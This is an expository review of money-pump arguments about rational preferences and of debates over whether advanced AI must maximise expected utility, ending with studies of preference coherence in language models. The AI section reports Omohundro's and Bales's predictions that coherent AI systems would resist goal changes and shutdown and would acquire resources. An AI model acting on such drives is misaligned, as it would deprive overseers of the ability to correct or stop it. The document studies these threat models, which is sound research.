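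She may not even have to refuse every exchange. Suppose she knows that the dean will offer the three exchanges once each. She can use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice and taking that prediction into account in the choice before it. She predicts that if she held B, she would pay to exchange it for A. Exchanging C for B would therefore bring her back to A, $60 poorer, and she would rather stop at C. She makes the first exchange, refuses the second, and ends up with C for $20, which she prefers to keeping A.

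The dean can exploit her despite her foresight by changing his offers. He first asks for $20 to go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B without charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to exchange A for C. She would accept C at the end because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. This means that refusing to pay would get her B, and she would rather have A, even for $20. So she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

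Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the pump in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) to avoid a weakness in an older one. The older argument assumed that the agent trusts herself to choose rationally even at stages she could reach only by choosing irrationally, but someone who has just made a mistake may reasonably expect to make another. In the newer pump, the rational choice under backward induction always ends the trading, so the argument only has to assume that she trusts herself at stages she could reach without a mistake.

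Gustafsson lists what else it assumes:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- A choice should depend only on the options still open, an assumption he calls decision-tree separability.
- If someone prefers one option to another, there is some fee, perhaps tiny, that she would pay to get it.
- Rational preferences never force anyone to act irrationally in any possible situation, and the dean's offers are a possible situation.

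Gustafsson also has to stop the academic from escaping by redescribing her options. She might say that she prefers B to "A for $20 when I could have had it free". He blocks this with a rule like the one Broome applied to Maurice's holidays, since he thinks it irrational to care about that difference.

### A pump for people with gaps

Someone with a preferential gap may have no cycle for the dean to exploit, so a money pump for completeness has to work differently. Suppose a job applicant holds an offer from Leeds (A) and has a preferential gap between it and an offer from Bristol (B). She would still have no preference between them if either salary were a few hundred pounds lower. A recruiter lets her exchange Leeds for Bristol, and then Bristol for Leeds at a salary £100 lower (A−). She has no preference between the two options at either step, so it seems that she may make both exchanges.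 She would then have a worse version of an offer she could have kept.

But nothing forces her to do this. She may stop at Bristol, and then the recruiter has only swapped one job for another. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, so he constructs a longer pump. The recruiter makes up to four offers, each to swap the original Leeds job for something else, and stops when she accepts one.

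| Offer | If she accepts | What she may end up with if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds at £100 less | Leeds at £200 less, or Bristol |
| 2 | Leeds at £200 less | Bristol |
| 3 | Bristol | Leeds, or Bristol at £100 less |
| 4 | Bristol at £100 less | Leeds |

She works backwards again. At the fourth offer she has a gap, so she may accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with Bristol at £100 less, which is worse than Bristol, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to Bristol. Gustafsson concludes that she should take Bristol. At the second offer she again has a gap and may do either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with Leeds at £200 less, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to Leeds at £100 less. So she should accept the first offer and lose £100, although she could have kept her job by refusing all four offers.

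This relies on a rule of caution that she must avoid a course that may end worse than the alternative and can't end better. Applying such a rule to one's own decisions is odd, since the applicant could simply decide to keep the Leeds job. Gustafsson defends the rule by returning to the recruiter's simpler pump. Making both exchanges there is irrational, and he thinks an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. That must be the first choice, because by the second the original Leeds job is gone and she has a gap between the options that remain. Whether the first choice is irrational can't depend on what she does next, so it is irrational even if she would have kept Bristol.

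The step about the second choice follows from decision-tree separability. If what she gave up earlier can make the second exchange irrational, Gustafsson has no argument for caution, and the longer money pump fails.

### Remembering what one has refused

The applicant could avoid all these losses by trading only for things she strictly prefers, since she would then never leave Leeds. But this policy can also keep an agent from getting something it prefers. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, describe someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. He holds a mushroom pizza (A), can exchange it for anchovy (B), and can then exchange anchovy for pepperoni (A+). If he trades only for what he strictly prefers, he refuses the anchovy and never gets the pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent like this does worse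 than it could, and would gain by committing in advance to trades that in effect complete its preferences.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the loss comes from the trading policy and proposed a better one, which he calls the Caprice Rule. An agent following the rule never settles for a result if it knows that another available plan leads to one it prefers. The man with the mushroom pizza knows he can get pepperoni, so he trades the mushroom for the anchovy. He may then keep the anchovy or trade it for the pepperoni.

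The rule also forbids an agent to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An applicant who has given up Leeds for Bristol therefore keeps Bristol when the recruiter offers her Leeds at £100 less. In the longer pump, she won't accept Leeds at £200 less after refusing it at £100 less, or Bristol at £100 less after refusing Bristol. She ends up with one of the jobs at its full salary.

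If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming, the rule never makes her act against a preference. Suppose it did. Then she has turned down A, the rule forbids X because X is worse than A, and she prefers X to Y, the only other option. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. But someone who looked ahead would not have turned down A to choose between two worse options.

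Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a more general result. At each stage, his agent considers the plans it finds acceptable and rules out any that was worse, at an earlier stage, than another of them. It may pick any plan that remains. He calls an agent invulnerable if no series of offers can make it accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. An agent with gaps in its preferences that follows this rule is invulnerable whether it keeps re-evaluating its plans, uses backward induction, or chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it.

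Petersen requires only that no chain of weak preferences leads back to its start with a strict preference along the way, not that all the agent's preferences are transitive. GARP forbids the same pattern in purchases. His results also cover choices with uncertain outcomes. For an agent that keeps re-evaluating, they require that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition is unnecessary if the agent uses backward induction. But the general rule of avoiding beaten options is not enough for such an agent, because the agent compares the options at each point without regard to the plans it has given up.

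### Sticking to a plan

Gustafsson objects that policies like the Caprice Rule make present choices depend on past ones. Once the applicant has moved to Bristol, the original Leeds job is a sunk cost. Someone who had never held that job could take either option if offered the same final choice, Bristol or Leeds at £100 less. He finds it hard to see why having once had a better job would make it irrational for the applicant to take the lower-paid Leeds one.

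But a person who honours a sunk cost usually gives up something she wants more, like someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket. The applicant gives up nothing she prefers. She has to pick one of the jobs, and her memory of the first exchange is at least as good a basis for choosing as a coin toss. She does need that memory, whereas an agent that always considers only the options still open does not.

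Gustafsson can accept that the agent is allowed to use such a tie-breaker. His argument for caution fails only if she is required to use it, because otherwise the second exchange remains permissible and he can still fault the first. A defender of gaps can say that an agent who knows how she would otherwise lose money is required to use it. Alternatively, the defender can deny that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. Gustafsson thinks banning the whole sequence would be useless without banning one of its steps, since people can make only one choice at a time. But a person can make a plan at the start and use it to guide each choice.

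The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in 1990 under the name of resolute choice, and it also offers a defence of cyclic preferences. The academic can resolve at the start to refuse all the dean's offers and keep A. But when the dean finally offers C, she must refuse it even though she prefers it to A. The applicant doesn't face this difficulty, but Quinn's self-torturer does when he reaches his chosen stopping point.

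Gustafsson considers several ways she might do this. She might act against her preference, but he thinks that would be irrational if her preferences already include everything she cares about. She might instead change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that she no longer wants C. That would save her $20, but it would also support his conclusion, since she would have escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences. Or she might come to care about keeping her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson answers that her reasons for making the plan no longer apply by the time C is on offer, and that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to keep it.

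Many people think they have some reason to do what they have resolved to do, and a supporter of McClennen can reject Gustafsson's standard of what it is rational to care about. But supporters of resolute choice have more to explain when preferences form a cycle, because the academic's plan has to outweigh what she wants at the moment of choice, while the applicant's plan only has to settle a choice between options she has not ranked.

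### Acting as if one's preferences were complete

If the Caprice Rule always makes the applicant keep Bristol after giving up Leeds, one could say she now prefers Bristol to the lower-paid Leeds job. In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that an agent following such a rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But we would be wrong to say it preferred hay all along, or to expect it to choose hay again tomorrow.

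His other reply uses two menus. Offered Leeds, Leeds with a raise, and Bristol, the applicant will take either Leeds with a raise or Bristol. An observer might explain this by her being indifferent between those two. If so, she should always take Bristol with a raise when offered Leeds with a raise, Bristol, and Bristol with a raise. But she may still take Leeds with a raise. A complete ranking that fits her behaviour on the first menu therefore doesn't fit her behaviour on the second, while an incomplete ranking fits both.

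These replies show that she still has a gap in her preferences, but they don't fully answer Wentworth. An observer who sees only one run of choices can always find a complete ranking that fits it, by putting whatever she ended up with at the top. Anyone who needs her to stay undecided halfway through a plan will care much more about that run than about what she might have chosen on another day.

The rule has a stronger effect when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the applicant exchanges Leeds for Bristol, thinking the matter is closed, and the recruiter then unexpectedly offers her Leeds at £100 less. She has to refuse, although she has a gap between the two. Petersen finds a limit to this effect. If the applicant can rank all the Leeds jobs against one another and all the Bristol jobs against one another, but no Leeds job against any Bristol job, then no series of surprises will settle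 her choice between the best job in each city.

### Transitivity and independence

The academic's full cycle is only one way to violate transitivity, and Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump doesn't cover the others. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent within each pair. She can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Her preferences are not transitive, but she has no reason to pay for two of the three exchanges that would bring her back to the cup she started with.

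Gustafsson adds small charges that turn her preferences into a full cycle. She prefers three lumps for 2 pence to one lump free. Two lumps taste the same to her as three, so she prefers two for a penny to three for 2 pence. One lump also tastes the same to her as two, so she prefers one free to two for a penny. The dean can now exploit her as he exploited the academic.

This works only because a penny is enough to break her indifference. A penny doesn't close a preferential gap, so the method fails for someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. The original three-offer pump doesn't work on her either, because she need not accept C at the end. Her preferences violate transitivity, but Gustafsson can rule them out only by appealing to completeness, so his argument for transitivity fails if his argument for completeness does.

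Another method, which Mongin calls the most interesting attempt to extend the pump, replaces the options with lotteries. Suppose a die decides how many lumps the coffee drinker gets:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cup | three lumps | one | two |
| Second cup | one | two | three |
| Third cup | two | three | one |

However the die lands, she likes the first cup at least as much as the second, and on a 1 or 2 she likes it more. So it seems she should prefer it. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the second cup to the third and the third to the first, which is the cycle the dean needs. But all three cups offer the same chances of one, two or three lumps. Someone who cares only about those chances will be indifferent between the cups and refuse to pay to swap them.

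Without completeness, the money pumps support only the weaker condition on chains of preferences that Petersen uses. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only this condition, which allows a person to prefer A to B and B to C without having any preference between A and C. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, finds that some agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if they follow the principle that one shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than another. This principle supports those who see no need to take the sweetened box.

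A money pump can also exploit agents who violate independence, such as the students who chose in line with the Allais paradox. Such a student prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Suppose she holds the 20 per cent chance as a two-stage draw, with a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage and then an 80 per cent chance of winning. Before the first stage, a trader offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses and reaches the second stage, he will offer her $3,000 for her gamble. She knows she would accept, so refusing to pay now amounts to taking a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. She prefers her 20 per cent chance of $4,000 even after paying $1, so she pays to keep a gamble she could have kept for free. Like the academic, she could avoid this by planning to refuse the $3,000 and keeping to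 the plan, but only if she acted against her preference at the time.

This pump doesn't depend on completeness, but it rules out only reversals like hers, and expected-utility theory needs a stronger form of independence. Gustafsson's arguments for the axioms build on one another:

| Axiom | Other axioms the argument relies on | Its main additional assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | None | The rule of caution |
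| Transitivity | Completeness | A small charge breaks any indifference, or the reasoning about the three cups is sound |
| Independence | Completeness, transitivity | Making one prize in a lottery worse makes the lottery worse |
| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity, independence | It is irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds |

The last of these is not quite a money pump. The pessimist who judged every lottery by its worst prize would pay $20 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of Amsterdam, so he gets something for his money, though very little.

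### Bad preferences or bad company

Gustafsson considers it irrelevant that most academics will never meet a dean who knows their preferences, has all three jobs to give and wants $20, because he isn't arguing that cyclic preferences are likely to cost anyone money. He thinks that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on the situation she is in, so one possible situation in which a set of preferences can be exploited is enough to condemn it. He does require that the trader know nothing relevant that she doesn't, since losing to someone better informed may show only ignorance.

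On this view, the $20 is evidence that her preferences are defective, because they lead her to take one result when she could have had another that she likes better. But this evidence gives her little practical reason to change them. If they serve her well with everyone she will ever deal with, changing them could leave her worse off than the dean would.

If we count every possible situation, we also include some where nobody does well. Suppose a trader offers someone $1, then $2 in its place, then $3, and so on without end. She can stop at any time and keep the money, but if she never stops, she must give it all back and pay a fee. Each offer is better than the last, which may seem to imply that she should accept them all and end up paying, even though all she has done is prefer more money to less. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require her to accept every offer, because she would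 then foresee the fee and refuse the first. But wherever she stops, she could have had more by going on.

He therefore treats only exploitation, not a missed sure gain, as a sign of irrationality. By that standard, the man who keeps his mushroom pizza and misses the pepperoni has not shown that his preferences are irrational. Petersen also requires that agents not miss sure gains, and proves that agents with gaps can meet this stricter standard whenever the number of possible plans is finite.

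## Whether advanced AI must maximise expected utility

Gustafsson used money pumps to argue about what rationality requires. Several AI researchers have used similar reasoning to predict how advanced AI will behave. Their coherence argument runs as follows:

1. Unless an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility, it will sometimes accept a needless loss, ending up with something worse by its own standards than it could have had.
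2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not accept needless losses.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

The argument began as a claim about self-improving AI. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that such systems would converge on the kind of agent that von Neumann described. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), Omohundro explained that the starting design wouldn't matter, because a system improving itself would remove any weakness that exposed it to loss, whether it began as a neural network or a theorem-prover.

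Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Even a system with harmless goals might therefore behave harmfully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the argument in essays of 2015 and 2019, described the supporting theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure".

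Three claims are easily confused: that rationality requires an agent to maximise expected utility, that training or competition will produce AI systems that do, and that such systems would be dangerous. Any of these could be true without the others.

### What the theorems assume

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that nobody has proved the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if it satisfies their axioms, but their theorem doesn't involve losses. Other results show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are sure to lose, but those results don't restrict the agent's preferences.

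The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest. Suppose an AI runs a farm and doesn't know whether the year will be wet or dry. The table gives the utility of each harvest.

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 4 | 0 |
| Millet | 0 | 4 |
| Maize | 1 | 1 |

Planting maize is a mistake, because tossing a coin between rice and millet gives an average of 2 whatever the weather. Maize also fails to maximise expected utility at any probability of rain, since either rice or millet will average at least 2. If maize yielded 3 in both kinds of year, no other policy would beat it in both wet and dry years, and it would maximise expected utility when the two were equally likely. Roughly, the theorem is that a policy avoids being beaten in this way exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities.

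But the theorem assumes that the numbers in the table represent the AI's preferences. If the AI had a preferential gap between a rice harvest and a millet harvest, no single set of numbers would represent its preferences, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Thornley finds the same problem in the paper by Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility maximisation from the avoidance of losses but overlooked completeness.

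A money pump for completeness would supply the missing step in the argument that advanced AI must maximise expected utility. But an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the pump by following the Caprice Rule, which forbids choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Gustafsson replied that a rational agent ignores the options it has already given up. Predicting that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility requires a different claim, that they will in fact ignore those options. That is hard to believe if remembering them takes no effort and protects a system from losses.

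The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied to Thornley that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem of his own. It describes an agent by the price it would pay to move from any situation to any other. The price is negative if the agent would need to be paid. The theorem assumes that no round trip costs the agent money overall. If the agent would pay $2 to move from the first situation to the second and $1 to move from the second to the third, it must then demand at least $3 to return to the first, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but said that ruling out cycles is not enough to get expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move. Shah shared the doubts about completeness, though he thought critics, himself included, had already made the point in other words.

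Another commenter compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which never loses anything by its own standards because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that neither maximises expected utility nor accepts needless losses. Thornley answered that an agent can be as powerful as you like and still have a preferential gap between two options. Someone else thought such an agent would hardly differ from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed that this was true of an agent with one gap, but said an agent with many might behave quite differently.

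He also accepted that the most powerful agents people build may well be close to expected-utility maximisers. He disputed the idea that money pumps would turn an agent into one if it didn't start that way.

### How much pressure there would be

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the first premise, but because an AI's preferences might violate continuity. An AI that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might pay a fixed sum to reduce that risk by any amount, however tiny. That isn't a sure loss, so no money pump rules it out. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for modelling how AI will behave. He thinks modellers could drop continuity, or keep it as a simplification.

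Bales's objections to the second premise matter more for prediction. The argument for that premise is that developers will work hard to make AI competent, customers will abandon weaker systems, and AI will help to improve its successors. If accepting needless losses makes a system less competent, these pressures should remove the weakness. Bales replies that companies also face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Presumably either the cycles do companies little harm or the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm.

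A trader could exploit an AI's cyclic preferences only if the trader knew them and controlled the goods the AI wanted, as the dean did with the academic. The trader could more easily take advantage of the AI by lying to it, threatening it or using better information about the stock market. Satisfying the axioms would not protect the AI against any of these.

Making preferences consistent also has drawbacks. It takes effort that developers could put into teaching the system about finance. It can also require too much computation. An agent that cares about how 50 goods combine has more than a quadrillion possible bundles to rank, so it may have to approximate. And an AI with cyclic preferences may not want to remove the cycle when it trains its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the successor has the same preferences except that it prefers A to C. The successor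 might then pay to swap C for A, leaving it with less money and an option the first AI likes less.

Bales concludes that the pressure should lead AI systems to approximate expected-utility maximisers, but mainly in situations they often meet and where someone might exploit them. Since these systems will deal with people, they may look coherent to us without being coherent in every situation.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, identifies three ways this pressure could act. An agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may reform them, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it originally had for $5. If it cares about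 its user's money, both it and its maker have a reason to change how it makes these choices.

An agent with cyclic preferences might not see its trades as a loss, because it liked each one and could count them as a series of improvements. Grace isn't sure that an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, since hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't stopped people from choosing in line with the Allais paradox.

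Grace's argument is strongest when an agent's preferences lead to waste. An agent with preferential gaps wastes nothing in the relevant sense if it plans ahead, as Petersen's agents do, so avoiding waste gives neither the agent nor its makers a reason to fill the gaps.

### Committees that sign contracts

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, gives examples of systems that have gaps but don't lose money. A committee with one pepperoni lover and one mushroom lover changes its pizza only if both members agree. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, but it will swap either for a pizza with both toppings. Nobody can lead it round in a circle at a loss, because it never accepts a swap that makes a member worse off. Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The job applicant with two utility functions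 works in the same way, with one committee member for each function. (The veto doesn't settle which pizza the committee should take if it starts with none.)

Wentworth also applies this to financial markets, where each trader can refuse a deal. If the traders who like gold get rich early, the market may end up holding more gold than it otherwise would, even at the same prices. The market's response to an offer depends on which traders have the money, so in general no single utility function describes it.

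Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that a committee would do better by getting rid of its gaps. Two friends, John and David, must agree on any change of pizza, and their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose that on 50 evenings John and David have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David the second, so they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 50 anchovy. If each promises to give up that veto, they will eat 50 anchovy pizzas and 50 pepperoni. David's total utility rises from 200 to 250, and John's from 150 to 200.

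The deal can fail if one kind of swap is more common than the other. With 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 80 to swap anchovy for pepperoni, David's total would fall from 260 to 220. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. If John always gives up his veto but David has only a one-in-four chance of giving up his, they can expect 80 anchovy pizzas and 20 pepperoni. Both gain, because they eat as much anchovy as before and pepperoni replaces mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell think that members of any such committee will keep making deals until the only gaps left are ones we can treat as ties, and that the committee will then have a single utility function.

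They acknowledge some weak points. The members have to agree about which offers are likely, and in the basic model the members ignore the future when voting on a swap but plan for it when signing the contract.

Thornley's reply focuses on this last point. An agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule, so it doesn't need the contract. An agent that can't look ahead won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change. The argument therefore applies only when something farsighted, such as a designer, sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

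Even then, completing the preferences may not help. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, so an agent that picks A misses an improvement. The other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, so an agent that picks B misses one. The agent will go wrong half the time whether its designer has it always pick A, always pick B or pick at random. Teaching it to look ahead would prevent all these mistakes.

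Wentworth answered that even agents that plan ahead seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that they can treat a possible later offer as part of a lottery. This works only for offers the agent can foresee. Thornley also conceded that an agent with a gap in its preferences may have no reason to resist if someone fills it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2025 thinking of intelligent agents as coalitions whose parts keep their own goals. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if a group maximises expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Ngo considers a weighted sum too inflexible. It also gives members a reason to misrepresent what they want, and he would rather look for ways of deciding that reward honesty. His proposal is still a sketch, but it offers an alternative to Wentworth and Lorell's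 view of what a committee becomes when its members learn to cooperate.

### What a coherent system would do

In 2018, Shah argued that even if advanced AI systems maximised expected utility, this wouldn't tell us whether they were dangerous. Bales illustrates the problem with an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. These trades could still maximise its utility if it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. More generally, any agent, even a robot that lies on the floor twitching, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

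If an agent can have preferences over entire histories of the world, including its own actions, the coherence argument rules out no behaviour. Maurice's distinction between two ways of staying at home works the same way. Shah later accepted that the argument has some content if we know what a system would do in situations it never meets. But he maintained that coherence implies danger only with further assumptions about the world or the system's goals.

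Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. The twitching robot may have internal preferences that conflict with its twitching, which would give it a reason to change. She compares two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit there, while the couple in the second can't agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. We expect only the second couple to drive off, once they settle their argument.

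Grace also expects an agent that reforms its preferences to change them as little as possible. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. It will then waste less, so it will probably pursue its existing goals more effectively. Ngo objected that this does not explain what it means for a real agent, as opposed to its behaviour, to maximise expected utility. Grace grants that it is unclear which parts of a system count as its preferences, and that her argument may not apply to a system that has none.

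Omohundro's predictions depend on a system's goals as well as its coherence. Bales suggests that AI systems may have fairly simple utility functions, because simple ones are easier to compute with. Suppose a system gets 1 unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, anywhere and at any time. It could always use more computers and more time to play, so it has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A system that cared only about winning today's game could be just as coherent, but it would have much less reason to do either.

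Current training gives some reason to expect systems that pursue particular results. When developers train a model to write software, they often reward it if the finished program passes a set of tests, whatever steps the model took to get there. This evidence comes from how people train AI, not from the coherence argument, and it doesn't show that the model will have goals beyond the task in front of it. Grietzer's agent, which gives great weight to how it acts, can also maximise expected utility.

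Incoherence would not make a system safe either. A company whose board votes for site A over B, B over C, and C over A for its next office can still make money, buy up its competitors and fight off a takeover.

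## What tests of language models' preferences have found

If training pushes AI systems towards coherence, today's language models should already be somewhat coherent. Researchers have tested this by having models choose between options thousands of times and checking whether a utility function fits the answers. Most of these tests resemble surveys more than records of purchases, because the model only names the option it would prefer and receives nothing.

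### Budgets and forced choices

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran an early test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. The model divided 100 points between two goods at each of 25 sets of prices. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for the model or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The researchers repeated each version 100 times and scored every run with the efficiency index, on which choices that satisfy GARP score 1. The model's average for each version was between 0.997 and 0.999, while people who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

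However, a model could score 1 without much thought by always spending half its points on each good, because fixed budget shares maximise a simple utility function. With only two goods, any choices that satisfy the weak axiom also satisfy GARP. The scores fell when the researchers stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or asked the models to choose from 11 ready-made bundles instead of dividing the points freely. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models a role, such as "economist", also substantially reduced their compliance with GARP.

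Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied a much wider range of outcomes than budget choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes each model would prefer, required the answer "A" or "B", and presented each pair in both orders. They then combined the answers and fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own average utility and amount of random variation.

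The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from choosing by coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems of their own, and that these become more coherent with scale. But outcomes drawn at random from such a mixed list are often far apart in value, so a model can have few cycles and still choose inconsistently between outcomes of similar value.

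### Seven versions of one outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models on finer differences. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. People and GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, and 100 remained. Each model compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each and in both orders. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it.

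Each model produced 3,000 curves, one for each ladder and comparison statement. The table gives the percentage of curves that never fell and the percentage with a statistically clear upward trend. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
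| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

The failures are surprising because the models could pick the better step of a ladder when they compared the steps directly. GPT-5.4 did so 99 per cent of the time. But when it compared the same steps with something else without reasoning, fewer than half of its curves followed the order of the steps. Many of the failures were small dips in curves that mostly rose.

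Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell in five of the six models and lowered it in GLM-4.5. Part of the gain may come from flatter curves, since a flat curve never falls. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all six models. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average curve was nearly flat. A flat curve can be coherent, because a slightly better outcome may still be worth far less than the alternative, but a model can also produce one by ignoring the improvement.

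Larger models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 without reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles among very different outcomes, so these results don't strictly contradict their finding about scale, but they suggest that it doesn't extend to small improvements. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this training makes the small models more coherent.

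They also found that models were less consistent about religion and personal freedom than about life and species, and suggested that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This explanation is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

### The axioms and the order of the options

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately and let models answer "Indifferent" as well as "A" or "B". For completeness, they asked each question, such as whether the model would take $100 today or $105 tomorrow, with the options in both orders. They counted a violation if the answer changed with the order or if the model called the options incomparable. For transitivity, they had models compare three options in pairs. For continuity, they offered a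 choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back. For independence, they checked whether a preference survived when they added the same chance of a third result to both options.

Across several model families, models that reasoned complied with the axioms more often than models that didn't. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so those results measure how well a model pursues a goal it has been given. Answers to questions without that instruction can also be hard to interpret. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B whether it preferred $20 or $30, its written reasoning arrived at "Indifferent", on the grounds that an AI can't receive money, but its final answer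 was B, the $30.

The order of the options had a large effect in another study. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, described by their expected return and how much it varied. The models had to answer without reasoning first, using a single token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step. Seven were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them, so Buchanan and Foster could read the probability of each answer directly. The others included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

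All 12 models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Each model's choices satisfied transitivity in 86 to 100 per cent of the triples that tested it. But when both options were the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models nearly always chose the same letter, scoring below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means always choosing one letter and 1 means an even split.

Buchanan and Foster calculated the transitivity scores after correcting for this bias. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, on the assumption that position adds a fixed amount to an option's appeal. The scores therefore describe the corrected ranking, and someone who asks a model only once may get an answer that depends on position. Buchanan and Foster think this matters only when two options are nearly equal.

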